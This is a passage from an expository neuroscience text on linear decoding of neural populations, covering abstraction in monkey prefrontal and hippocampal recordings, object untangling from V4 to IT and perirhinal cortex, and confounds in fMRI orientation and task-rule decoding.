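*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar test to variables that have no obvious visual form. Monkeys held down a button, looked at one of four pictures, and then had to either release the button or keep holding it. For two of the pictures, a correct response earned a reward, and for the other two it only avoided a time-out. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four pictures changed at once without warning, and later changed back. The researchers call the two sets of rules contexts. After a switch, the monkeys got the first picture wrong more often than not, but then performed above chance on pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had apparently inferred that the context had changed.

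Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these groupings correspond to context, reward and correct action, and most of the others don't correspond to any particular variable. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoders tested on held-out trials could read out nearly all 35 groupings in every area.

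Bernardi and colleagues then measured cross-condition generalisation by fitting a decoder to some conditions and testing it on others. For instance, a decoder might be trained to distinguish the contexts using only rewarded conditions, then tested on unrewarded ones. They averaged the score over the different ways of choosing the conditions. If every condition had its own random pattern, the decoder would do no better than chance on the new conditions. It succeeds if switching context shifts the activity in roughly the same direction whether or not there is a reward. They call a variable abstract when it passes this test.

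Few groupings generalised across conditions. In the period just before the monkeys responded to a new picture, context and the previous trial's reward generalised in all three areas, but the previous action generalised only in the two prefrontal areas. In anterior cingulate cortex, decoding accuracy for context in this period was about 90% and the cross-condition score was about 80%. After the picture appeared, decoding accuracy for context in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was also about 90%, but the cross-condition score was at chance, a difference that decoding accuracy alone would not have shown.

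As a check, the researchers used an artificial network, because they knew what they had trained it to do. They had trained it to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as greater than 4 or not. A linear decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four from the network's last hidden layer almost perfectly. Only the two groupings used in training generalised across digits better than chance. This shows that a variable can be useful without being abstract, since a linear output unit could have learned any of the other 33 groupings from that layer.

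Bernardi and colleagues also compared correct trials with errors. Cross-condition scores for context were about 7 to 11 percentage points lower on error trials, depending on the area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 5 to 7 points on average, but these estimates were about three times as uncertain and the difference was not significant. The result links generalisation to correct behaviour, but it is weak evidence that ordinary decodability has no such link.

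### The benefits of many dimensions

An arrangement that is ideal for generalisation can limit what a linear decoder can distinguish. In the juice example, the activity of neurons 1 and 2 places the four kinds of trial at the corners of a square. A decoder fitted to distinguish the first half from the second on juice trials also works on trials without juice, but no linear decoder can identify which picture is on the screen.

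Neuron 3 makes the picture linearly decodable, and its firing rate determines whether decoders for the other variables still generalise. Suppose it fires at 5 spikes per second instead of 10 when both of the other neurons are active. Weights of 1, 1 and −4 then recover the picture. A decoder for the half of the session, fitted to the two kinds of juice trial with its boundary midway between them, also classifies the trials without juice correctly. If neuron 3 fires at 10, one of the trials without juice lands exactly on the boundary, and at higher rates it lands on the wrong side. Moderate nonlinear mixing therefore allows both generalisation and a full range of groupings.

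The monkeys' neural activity seems to be a compromise of this kind. Bernardi and colleagues averaged decoding accuracy over all 35 groupings, a score they call shattering dimensionality. The score was 70% to 75% before the picture appeared and 88% to 89% afterwards. Both results were higher than they would be if context, reward and action formed a perfect box, the three-dimensional version of the square.

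High dimensionality allows flexible readout, since a downstream neuron could learn a new grouping just by changing its weights. In one experiment, electrodes recorded 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys memorising two objects in order. The choice of objects and the kind of memory test made 24 conditions, with 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible binary labellings. When the population was enlarged by resampling the recorded neurons, linear decoders could implement nearly all of these labellings. With simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task, they could implement fewer than 2⁸ (256). On error trials in one of the memory tests, the number of labellings that decoders could implement dropped sharply, although they could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials.

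The simulated neurons also show that a large N does not by itself make every labelling separable. If each neuron responds to a single variable, or adds up separate effects of several, the 24 points lie in a flat space of few dimensions, however many neurons there are, and so are not in general position. Diverse nonlinear mixing spreads the points across more dimensions. A linear decoder can then separate more labellings, so each successful decoding is less informative about what the area is for.

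It is less clear how common such mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area. The amount of mixing may also change within a single decision. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal activity first combined the numbers with details such as their order, then shifted to a low-dimensional code for "same" or "different" that generalised to new pairs of numbers. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded from people who chased virtual prey with a joystick. The neurons responded to combinations of gaze direction and the positions of the player, prey and predator, and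 the geometry of these responses still supported generalisation.

### Continuous variables

Cover's result and manifold capacity concern categories, but much of what an animal needs to know, such as an object's position, is continuous. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) extended the theory to continuous variables in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*. They divide a variable's range into P bins and treat all the responses in a bin as one manifold. The weighted sum must come within a tolerance ε of the bin's value for every response in the bin. The regression capacity is the largest P/N for which suitable weights exist.

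For single points with no tolerance, this capacity is 1 instead of 2, because the weighted sum must equal an exact value for each point, not just fall on the correct side of a threshold. A larger tolerance raises the capacity. As with categories, manifolds with a larger radius or more dimensions lower it.

Slatton and colleagues applied the method to recordings from monkeys that viewed objects against varied backgrounds. They examined the object's size, horizontal position and vertical position, one at a time, using five bins with 15 stimuli each. Within a bin, the background and the rest of the object's pose could vary freely. They then projected the activity onto random directions and looked for the smallest number of directions that still gave at least an even chance of finding suitable weights. For all three variables, this number fell from the raw image pixels to V4, and again from V4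 to IT.

Finding suitable weights would show little here, because 75 random directions are generally enough to fit any values to 75 stimuli. The evidence is the drop from stage to stage. An earlier analysis of the same recordings with ordinary cross-validated decoders found the same ordering. Slatton and colleagues interpret the critical number as the number of neurons a downstream reader would need. This interpretation is only approximate, because each random direction mixes the activity of all the recorded neurons.

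In these recordings, an object's size and position became easier to decode linearly. One might expect the visual system to discard them while recognising the object, since they are nuisance variation for a decoder of object identity.

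## Recordings that show objects becoming linearly readable

A monkey can recognise an object in a fraction of a second, although it almost never sees the same image of it twice. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, argued that recognition is hard mainly because of the format in which information leaves the retina, and that the visual pathway solves the problem by changing that format. Their argument and the recordings behind it helped make linear decoding a standard test of explicit representation in vision.

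### Crumpled sheets of paper

About a million cells carry signals from the retina to the brain, so each glimpse is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. DiCarlo and Cox describe the object manifolds of two people, Joe and Sam, as curved surfaces in this space, like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets don't pass through each other, so each point belongs to only one of the men, but no flat boundary separates Joe's points from Sam's. DiCarlo and Cox allow that two different objects can produce the same image if something hides most of an object or the viewer sees it from an awkward angle. The viewer then has to judge which object is more likely.

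The brain's solution to object recognition can be described as one very complicated decision rule applied to the retina's output, or as a series of transformations followed by a simple rule. DiCarlo and Cox admit that the difference is largely terminological. They prefer the series because it fits the sequence of visual areas, and because a single neuron could plausibly act as the linear decoder at the end. They chose to treat the transformations as representing the object and the linear decoder as deciding what it is.

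To illustrate the tangling, DiCarlo and Cox generated 120-by-120-pixel pictures of two model faces, with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. Even when plotted along the three dimensions that best separated the faces and their poses, the pictures formed two tangled surfaces, and so did the responses of 500 simulated V1 neurons. The responses of 500 simulated IT neurons formed two smooth, separate sheets. However, DiCarlo and Cox had assigned each of these neurons a preference for one of the faces and for a range of poses, as recordings from IT suggested, instead of computing its responses from the pictures, because nobody knew how to do that. The simulation therefore shows what an untangled population would look like, but recordings are needed to show whether IT is untangled.

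The plots of tangled faces are also weaker evidence than they look. In the full space of 14,400 pixels, a flat boundary can generally split thousands of pictures into any two groups. A three-dimensional plot can't show whether a boundary fitted to some views of Joe would correctly classify the others.

### Flattening without collapsing

Textbooks used to describe the ideal IT neuron as one that responds to a particular object wherever it is and however it is turned. A population of such neurons would collapse each object manifold to a single point. Identity would be easy to read, but position and pose would be gone. DiCarlo and Cox proposed that IT flattens the manifolds and lines them up instead, which takes only neurons with limited tolerance. Two neurons with invented firing rates are enough to show how this works:

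| Object | Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Centre | 40 | 20 | +20 | 60 |
| Cup | Side | 20 | 10 | +10 | 30 |
| Shoe | Centre | 20 | 40 | −20 | 60 |
| Shoe | Side | 10 | 20 | −10 | 30 |

Neuron 1 prefers the cup and neuron 2 the shoe, and both fire half as much when the object is off to the side. Neither neuron's rate identifies the object on its own. Neuron 1, for example, fires at 20 spikes per second both for a cup at the side and for a shoe in the centre. But neuron 1's rate minus neuron 2's is positive for the cup and negative for the shoe at either position, and the sum of the rates gives the position of either object. Each neuron's rate is the product of one number for the object and another for the position, so the neuron prefers the same object at both positions even though its rate changes. DiCarlo and colleagues call this property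 tolerance, and argue that single neurons need tolerance and not full invariance. In recordings they review, the IT neurons most selective for shape tend to be the least tolerant, so few neurons come close to the textbook ideal.

The drawback of a flat boundary is that it classifies every pattern of activity on Joe's side as Joe, including patterns quite unlike any that Joe produces. DiCarlo and Cox reply that most of those patterns can never occur, because firing rates have upper and lower limits and neurons with overlapping preferences can't vary independently. But a stranger's face produces a pattern that can occur, and whether it falls on Joe's side has to be tested by experiment.

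### Reading 77 pictures from IT

The recordings came from *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Hung, Kreiman and colleagues, 2005). Two monkeys kept their eyes on a central point while 77 greyscale pictures appeared one at a time, each for 93 milliseconds and followed by an equally long blank. The pictures fell into eight groups: toys, food, human faces, monkey faces, hands and other body parts, vehicles, white boxes, and cats and dogs. The monkeys earned rewards for holding their gaze and didn't have to recognise anything. The researchers recorded spikes at more than 300 sites in the front part of IT, one site after another, and later combined the data as if they had recorded all the sites at once. The spikes at each site could come from several neurons.

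For every site they counted the spikes in four 50-millisecond windows, starting 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and gave the counts to linear decoders. The decoders' accuracy on single trials that had played no part in the fitting was:

| Question | 100 sites | 256 sites | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the 8 groups? | 81% | 94% | 12.5% |
| Which of the 77 pictures? | 49% | 72% | 1.3% |

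Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of sites. The researchers took this as a sign that the information is spread across many neurons rather than carried by a few cells that each represent one object.

The decoder with 256 sites had 1,024 inputs and only 77 pictures, so it might have scored well even if IT gave every picture a random pattern. Two controls make that explanation less likely. Decoding became substantially worse when Hung and colleagues sorted the pictures into arbitrary groups, but only slightly worse when they fitted the decoder to 70% of the pictures and tested it on the other 30%. However, they hadn't equalised the pictures for brightness or contrast, and they note that such simple properties are enough to guess the group some of the time.

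They also tested whether the decoders still worked when the pictures changed position or size. At another 71 sites, they showed each picture in five versions. The standard one was 3.4 degrees across, a little less than the width of two thumbs at arm's length, and lay at the centre of gaze. The others were half that size, double that size, or shifted to the side by 2 or 4 degrees. When they fitted a decoder to one version and tested it on the others, performance fell by less than 10%.

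The monkeys had seen each standard picture about 30,000 times and each of the other versions about 500 times, so they might have learned this tolerance object by object. To test this, the researchers compared responses at 13 sites to ten familiar objects and ten that the monkey had never seen. Their index of tolerance averaged 0.46 for the familiar objects and 0.51 for the new ones, not a significant difference. They could make this comparison only for single sites, because each recording session needed a fresh set of objects.

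### What the decoder itself contributes

DiCarlo and Cox report that the same decoders failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, which is evidence that a well-fitted decoder would not succeed just anywhere in the visual system. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, so moving a picture by a few degrees changes which neurons respond to it, and weights fitted to the original neurons are then of little use. Hung and colleagues expected that pictures in a fixed position could still be told apart from the activity of an area like V1, but that this ability would not generalise. The simulated result depends on how accurate the model of V1 is, so a comparison between two recorded areas is better evidence.

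The researchers also tried nonlinear decoders on IT, but these did no better than linear ones once there were more than 64 sites. DiCarlo and Cox take this as further support for the view that IT has already done the difficult computation. The support is fairly weak, because a nonlinear decoder fitted to few examples can easily miss information that is there. Each picture appeared at least ten times and 70% of those trials were used for fitting, which gives a minimum of about 540 trials for 1,024 inputs.

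Activity in a single 12.5-millisecond window, about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared, was enough to identify the group on 70% of trials. Sites produced 0.18 spikes on average in that window, so most of them didn't fire in it on a given trial. DiCarlo and Cox argue that this timing leaves too little time for signals to reach IT, return to V1 and travel to IT again before a good representation forms. It doesn't rule out feedback within an area or between neighbouring areas.

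Hung and colleagues recorded the sites separately, so noise that neurons share from moment to moment could not affect the decoder. They treat their scores as a lower bound because correlations between neurons might contain extra information. But shared noise can also reduce decoding accuracy, so the true figure might be higher or lower.

An area that receives input from IT, such as the prefrontal cortex, could in theory compute the same weighted sums on a single trial, and might switch between identifying an object and categorising it by changing the weights. But the researchers point out that their results don't imply that the brain relies only on IT, or that it reads IT in the way their decoders do. In most of these recordings, the monkeys' behaviour did not depend on recognition. At about a hundred sites, the researchers compared passive viewing with a task in which the monkeys had to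 match objects, and a site's ability to distinguish two objects was the same in both. This makes the signal's format seem automatic, but doesn't show whether any downstream area was using the signal.

### From V4 to IT

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance (‘Invariance’) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared recordings from V4 and IT. They found that the IT population was both more selective for combinations of features and more tolerant of changes that leave an object's identity the same. Recognition gets easier only if both increase. A neuron that fired equally for every image would be perfectly tolerant but useless for recognition. Retinal responses differ for almost any two images, but they have hardly any tolerance. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, weighted sums over a few hundred IT neurons generalise almost perfectly to objects shifted by up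 to 3 degrees, shrunk to a third or enlarged to three times their size, or placed on a different background.

If IT flattens object manifolds instead of collapsing them, position and size should remain readable there. Hung and colleagues found that a decoder could read both, at least coarsely. It could tell which of three positions or three sizes a picture had, whatever the object, using the same recording sites that identified the object. How well a site signalled the object correlated only weakly with how well it signalled position or size, which is consistent with neurons that each carry some information about both.

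The capacity analysis by Slatton and colleagues found that position and size are easier to read from IT than from V4, and linear decoders fitted to recordings from both areas show the same for pose. Position becomes easier to read even though IT neurons respond to large parts of the visual field. On a varied background, an early neuron responds to the background as well as the object, so its firing rate is a poor guide to where the object is. Later stages separate the two. IT also retains some sensitivity to how coarse or fine the detail in an image is. *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex* reports that most neurons there initially prefer coarse detail, while about 6% prefer fine detail.

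Other variables follow a similar course at earlier stages. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* compares responses to natural-looking textures with responses to noise that lacks their structure. The measure is d′, the difference between the two average responses in units of their spread. It is positive when a site prefers the natural texture. It averaged −0.07 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. These are averages over single sites, not scores for a population. If some V1 sites preferred natural textures and others preferred noise, a linear decoder could give them weights of opposite sign and might do quite well despite an average near zero.

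### The same information in two formats

The data processing inequality doesn't guarantee that a few hundred neurons from an earlier area carry as much information as a few hundred from a later one, and the experiments described so far didn't measure the total information in each sample. In *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust (2016) estimated both the total and the linearly readable part from recordings made while monkeys searched for a target.

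The monkeys saw a cue and then a series of pictures, and had to shift their gaze to a dot when the cued picture came up. Each of four pictures could be the one cued or the one shown, which makes 16 combinations, of which 4 were matches and 12 were distractors. The researchers counted spikes between 50 and 220 milliseconds after each picture appeared, before the monkeys moved their eyes. They combined recordings from many sessions into two populations of 164 neurons each, one from IT and one from perirhinal cortex, which receives input from IT.

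A decoder could cheat at this problem if one picture turned up more often among the distractors than among the matches. Pagan and colleagues therefore compared the four matches with four distractors at a time, chosen so that every picture appeared once as the one seen and once as the one sought. Knowing only what the monkey was looking at, or only what it was looking for, was then no help. With two pictures, A and B, this is the exclusive-or problem again. Suppose one neuron depends on what the monkey sees and another on what it seeks, and write their rates as differences from average:

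| Seen | Sought | Match? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Sum squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | +1 | +1 | +2 | 4 |
| A | B | No | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | No | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | Yes | −1 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

The sum averages zero for both matches and distractors, so no cut-off on it will separate them. Its variance differs, because the sum is either +2 or −2 for matches and always zero for distractors. Squaring the sum turns this difference in variance into a difference in mean, which a linear decoder can use.

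A linear decoder identified matches much less well from IT recordings than a nonlinear decoder, which chose whichever answer made the observed activity more probable. A linear decoder did about as well on perirhinal cortex as the nonlinear decoder did on IT. The two populations carried similar total information, but more of it was linearly readable in perirhinal cortex. This is the clearest separation of information from format in these experiments, because a difference in total information can't explain the difference in the linear scores.

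Pagan and colleagues then asked what computation could get from one format to the other. Their decoder computes

f(r) = λ₁(e₁·r)² + λ₂(e₂·r)² + … + λ_N(e_N·r)² + m·r + k

and reports a match if the result is positive. Each e is a list of weights, so every term in the first part is a weighted sum that the decoder squares and then multiplies by a number λ. These terms pick up differences in variance. The term m·r is an ordinary linear decoder and picks up differences in mean, and k sets the threshold. The directions e are the eigenvectors of

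Q = ½(Σ₂⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)

and the λs are its eigenvalues, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the responses to matches and distractors. If the responses in each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, no decoder can do better. The steps also resemble a standard model of certain V1 neurons, so they are not far-fetched as a piece of biology.

This decoder did significantly better on IT than a linear one and nearly as well as the best nonlinear one, matching the performance of a linear decoder in perirhinal cortex. With 164 random directions in place of the fitted ones, it did no better than linear decoding of IT, and even 1,000 random directions helped only a little. About 14,000 would be enough to match the fitted decoder exactly. So random nonlinear mixing can make a variable linearly readable, but it may take far more neurons than mixing that suits the task. A related analysis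 by the same researchers, *Maximum Variance Differentiation (MVD) explains the transformation from IT to Perirhinal cortex*, concluded that most of IT's information about matches lies in the variances, where a linear decoder can't read it.

Hung and colleagues found that nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones at reading the identity of a picture from IT, but this evidently doesn't hold for every variable in the same area.

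These results make it plausible, but don't prove, that perirhinal cortex gets the signal by transforming input from IT. Information about matches appears earlier in IT, and a simple model can convert one format into the other. But both areas might also receive some of this information from elsewhere, since memory of the target has to reach the visual pathway somehow. The areas also differ only in degree. Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, had monkeys search for objects that varied in position, size and background. They found a linearly readable match signal in IT itself, and it reflected the monkeys' confusions. An animal might therefore be able to act on IT's signal without waiting for perirhinal cortex to reformat it.

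### Images that take longer

Objects become linearly readable later in some images than in others. In one experiment, researchers showed monkeys 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and asked them to choose which of two objects they had just seen. They compared the monkeys with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that processes each image in a single forward pass. They identified 266 "challenge" images on which the monkeys were much more accurate than the network, and 149 "control" images on which the two were about equally accurate. They also recorded from 424 sites in IT and fitted separate linear decoders to every 10 milliseconds of activity. For each image, they noted when the decoder first matched the monkeys' accuracy.

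The median time was 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 for challenge images. Neurons in both IT and V4 began to respond at the same time for the two sets, so slow signals from the eye can't explain the delay. From about 150 milliseconds, IT neurons fired more strongly for the challenge images. The delay also appeared when the monkeys only looked at the images. The researchers concluded that recurrent connections, which return signals to the same area or an earlier one, finish the untangling during the extra time. Consistent with this, very deep networks and shallower networks with recurrent connections predicted the late activity better than ordinary feedforward ones, suggesting that recurrence may serve the same function as extra layers.

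However, a delay alone doesn't prove recurrence. The match signal in perirhinal cortex also takes time to become linearly readable, and *The Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual Target Search* (2015) shows that a model with no recurrence and no memory reproduces this delay, because the activity arriving from IT changes over the course of the response. The argument for recurrence in IT is stronger because the IT experiment ruled out a later onset in V4, but V4's later activity may still have been less informative for one set of images than for the other.

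These decoders also changed their weights faster than a downstream neuron can change its synapses. Weights fitted to IT activity between about 100 and 130 milliseconds did not work at later times, so the experimenters fitted new ones for each 10-millisecond window. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar complication for faces, with the same IT neurons carrying a code for perception and a code for memory at different times. A neuron with fixed weights would have to read IT at the right moment, or use weights that work tolerably well throughout the response. Its accuracy could be a good deal lower than the best score in any one window.

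## fMRI decoding and its confounds

When Hung and colleagues decoded groups of pictures from IT cortex, they noted that differences in brightness and contrast might have helped the decoder. Any difference between conditions that affects the recorded activity can raise a decoder's score, even if the experimenter didn't intend it. Such differences are harder to trace in fMRI because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. Two disputes illustrate the problem. One is about decoding the orientation of lines from V1, where electrode recordings had long shown what the neurons respond to. The other is about decoding the rules people follow in a task, for which researchers had no such independent evidence.

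### Orientation from coarse voxels

V1 neurons that prefer the same orientation are grouped in columns. Human columns are 0.7 to 0.8 millimetres wide, and a full set covering every orientation spans about 2 millimetres. A 3-millimetre voxel covers roughly two full sets, so it should respond about equally to all orientations.

In 2005 two teams nevertheless decoded orientation from voxels much larger than a column. Haynes and Rees decoded it even for gratings (patches of parallel stripes) that people could not consciously see. Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed four people a striped ring at one of eight orientations for 16 seconds per trial. The stripes jumped to a new position every 250 milliseconds, so no point on the screen was reliably brighter for one orientation than for another. The decoder computed a weighted sum of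 400 voxels in V1 and V2 for each orientation and chose the orientation with the largest sum. Its typical error ranged from 18 to 31 degrees across the four people, compared with 53 degrees for guessing. In two people, weights fitted on one day still worked more than a month later.

Kamitani and Tong suggested that the voxels sample the columns unevenly. A voxel that includes slightly more cortex tuned to vertical lines will respond slightly more to them, and so will a voxel whose blood vessels serve the vertical columns better than the others. A decoder can combine many of these weak preferences. Suppose a voxel's average responses to two orientations differ by a fifth of the trial-to-trial noise (an invented figure). A decoder using this voxel alone would be right on 54% of trials. With 400 such voxels and independent noise, a decoder with the best weights would be right on 98%.

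In a simulation, decoding was poor when the columns were perfectly regular, but the results were much like the real data when the columns were slightly irregular. Uneven sampling of the columns could therefore produce the result, though the simulation doesn't establish that it did. If it did, fMRI could detect structure finer than its voxels, and that possibility encouraged many researchers to apply MVPA elsewhere in the brain.

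### A map across the whole of V1

V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field, with neighbouring neurons responding to neighbouring places. *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* (Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues, 2011) found that orientation preferences follow the same layout. Three people viewed a ring of stripes that turned through 16 orientations every 24 seconds. Voxels for places directly above or below the centre of gaze tended to prefer vertical stripes, and voxels for places to the left or right preferred horizontal ones. In general, voxels preferred stripes that pointed towards the centre of gaze, a pattern known as a radial bias.

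A decoder could use this pattern even if uneven columns contributed nothing. To test this, Freeman and colleagues grouped voxels that responded to similar directions from the centre of gaze and averaged the responses within each group. This should blur away irregularities in the columns but keep the map. Decoding stayed well above chance even with very few groups, whereas averaging the same number of randomly chosen voxels reduced it to chance.

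They also did the reverse, removing from each voxel's signal the part that a radial preference would produce. Accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, with chance at about 6%. Removing a part that matched a randomly assigned preference left accuracy at 43%, so the procedure itself lowered accuracy somewhat, but much less than removing the radial part did. The remaining 20% was within the range they expected from errors in measuring the map.

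Kamitani and Tong had already looked for a radial bias and concluded that it contributed little. They divided the visual field into 16 sectors and equalised the average response of each sector on every trial, which raised the typical error only from about 23 to 27 degrees. But this removes only the response that the voxels in a sector share. If some voxels have a stronger radial preference than others, a decoder can still use the difference. Freeman and colleagues' test was more thorough because they fitted the size of the radial component separately for each voxel.

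Freeman and colleagues also weakened another argument that orientation decoding relies on columns. Other researchers had inferred that the orientation information was fine-grained because smoothing the fMRI image impaired decoding, and because some decoding survived when they removed the smooth, large-scale part of the image. Freeman and colleagues applied the same filters while decoding the position of a pair of wedges in the visual field, which nobody attributes to irregular columns, and got nearly identical results. This can happen because a large map contains sharp changes as well as gradual ones, for example where it reverses at the border of V1.

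### The edge of the stimulus

The map might arise because V1 responds more strongly to radial lines, or because the stimulus contains more for V1 to respond to when its lines are radial. Carlson (2014) argued from simulated voxel responses that the radial bias is a by-product of the stimulus's edge.

Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, developed this idea into a broader account. An endless grating has one orientation and one spatial frequency (the number of stripes per degree of visual angle). Cutting it off at an edge adds components with other orientations and frequencies. Roth and colleagues call this effect vignetting.

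A little geometry shows why it favours radial stripes. Draw the grating as an arrow k that points across the stripes, with a length equal to the spatial frequency. An edge adds components that differ from k by some amount s in the direction across the edge. Take k = 0.5 and s = 0.2 stripes per degree for illustration:

| Stripes at the edge of a ring | Added component | New spatial frequency | Change in orientation |
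|---|---|---|---|
| Radial (they meet the edge at right angles) | s at right angles to k | √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 | 22 degrees |
| Tangential (they run along the edge) | s in line with k | 0.5 ± 0.2 = 0.3 or 0.7 | None |

Suppose a voxel contains equal numbers of neurons preferring each orientation, all tuned to about 0.5 stripes per degree. The component at 0.54 still drives neurons in the voxel well, though ones with a slightly different preferred orientation. The components at 0.3 and 0.7 drive the voxel's neurons poorly. The voxel therefore responds more to radial stripes, although it has no preference for any orientation.

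Roth and colleagues tested this by changing the edges. They multiplied the stripes by a pattern of either rings around the centre of gaze or wedges pointing towards it. The edges of the rings favour radial stripes. The edges of the wedges run at right angles to those of the rings, so the team's model predicted a preference for tangential stripes instead. The model had no overall orientation preference at any location, so the reversal it predicted could not have come from a true preference in V1.

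The reversal appeared in data from 13 people. Voxels that preferred radial stripes with the rings tended to prefer tangential stripes with the wedges. A decoder fitted and tested on the same kind of pattern did well. When it was fitted on rings and tested on wedges, or vice versa, it scored below chance, which means it was systematically wrong. After the researchers shifted the labels of one set by 90 degrees, the decoder did almost as well across the two kinds of pattern as it had within one.

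This is a cross-condition test like the one Bernardi and colleagues used in monkeys. Ordinary cross-validation would have suggested that the voxels carried information about the stripes' orientation, which they did, but only for someone who already knew what the edges looked like.

Freeman and colleagues used a sensible control for edge effects, but it did not rule out vignetting. They repeated their experiment with a ring that faded out over 5 degrees, leaving no visible edge. The radial map remained, which they took as evidence against an edge effect. According to Roth and colleagues, however, any change in contrast causes vignetting, and a gradual change only spreads it over more of the visual field. Their patterns produced similar effects with sharp and smooth transitions.

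### Replies from the fine-scale side

Defenders of a fine-scale signal designed stimuli that should not be decodable from a large-scale map. In *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) compared gratings tilted equally far to either side of vertical, which a general preference for vertical lines would not distinguish, and spirals winding in opposite directions, which a radial preference would not distinguish. Decoding succeeded in both cases. However, V1 might have more than one large-scale bias. Freeman, Heeger and Merriam later found a preference for vertical lines near the centre of gaze and a radial preference further out. On the diagonals of the visual field, one 45-degree spiral has vertical lines where the opposite spiral has horizontal ones, so a vertical preference could make them decodable.

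In *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (2017), Alink, Walther and colleagues found 2-millimetre voxels with reliably opposite orientation preferences intermixed within a small patch of V1. Orientation could be decoded from either set of voxels alone. A single smooth map can't explain this. Roth and colleagues reply that the stimulus had straight edges as well as curved ones, so vignetting should have produced a mixture of radial and tangential preferences. That would explain the mixture, but it is less clear that it explains why opposite preferences occur so close together.

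*Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding* (Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues, 2017) tested the edge account directly and found that decoding does not depend on activity at the edge. This counts against the idea that only voxels at the edge matter. It is weaker evidence against vignetting in general, which can affect any voxel where the contrast changes.

Roth and colleagues offer two more arguments against columns as the source of the decoded signal. Smaller voxels should mix fewer columns and so show a stronger columnar signal, but the group found no sign of one even with 0.9-millimetre voxels. In an earlier experiment, some of its members shifted the scanner's slices by 1 millimetre so that each voxel covered different columns, and decoding accuracy did not change.

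Vignetting also explains only part of the orientation signal in V1. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, used responses from eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They compared two models. The first pooled all orientations equally, so it could reproduce vignetting but not a true orientation preference. The second could weight each orientation separately. On average, the second model predicted new responses no better than the first, but it did better in the voxels with the clearest signals. The preferences of those voxels formed a smooth, mostly radial map, which remained after the researchers removed everything the first model could explain.

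The large-scale map is therefore partly real and partly a product of the stimuli. Columns could also contribute weakly, but most of the information a decoder uses at ordinary fMRI resolution seems to come from the large-scale map.

Many conclusions still hold after this correction. Kamitani and Tong also showed people two overlapping gratings and found that they could decode which one a person was attending to. As Roth and colleagues point out, attention must have changed activity in V1 whatever the spatial scale of the signal. Likewise, the orientation of Haynes and Rees's invisible gratings must have affected V1 activity, whatever the scale. But the decoder's success doesn't show that the code is fine-grained. V1 does have a fine-grained code for orientation, but the evidence for it comes from other methods.

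### Task rules and the missing sign

Frontal and parietal regions become active in many demanding tasks, but conventional fMRI analysis had revealed little about what they represent. MVPA seemed to do better, and several teams used it to decode which of two rules a person was applying. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) pointed out in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* that this apparent advantage could have a trivial source.

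A conventional analysis computes the difference in activity between rule A and rule B for each person and averages these differences across people. A typical MVPA study instead computes each person's decoding accuracy and averages the accuracies. Accuracy reflects the size of a difference but not its direction. In this invented example, a region's activity depends only on how long people take to respond:

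| Person | Reaction time, A | Reaction time, B | Activity, A | Activity, B | A − B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 ms | 800 ms | 7.0 | 8.0 | −1 | 84% |
| 2 | 800 ms | 700 ms | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1 | 84% |
| 3 | 650 ms | 750 ms | 6.5 | 7.5 | −1 | 84% |
| 4 | 850 ms | 750 ms | 8.5 | 7.5 | +1 | 84% |
| Average | 750 ms | 750 ms | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 84% |

Two people find rule A easier and two find rule B easier, so the rules are equally hard on average and the conventional analysis correctly finds no difference. If activity varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.5, a decoder with its cut-off halfway between a person's two averages will be right on 84% of trials. High activity indicates rule B for person 1 and rule A for person 2, but the decoder is equally accurate for both. Any consistent difference within a person raises accuracy above 50%, so opposite differences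 that cancel in the conventional analysis add up in the decoding analysis.

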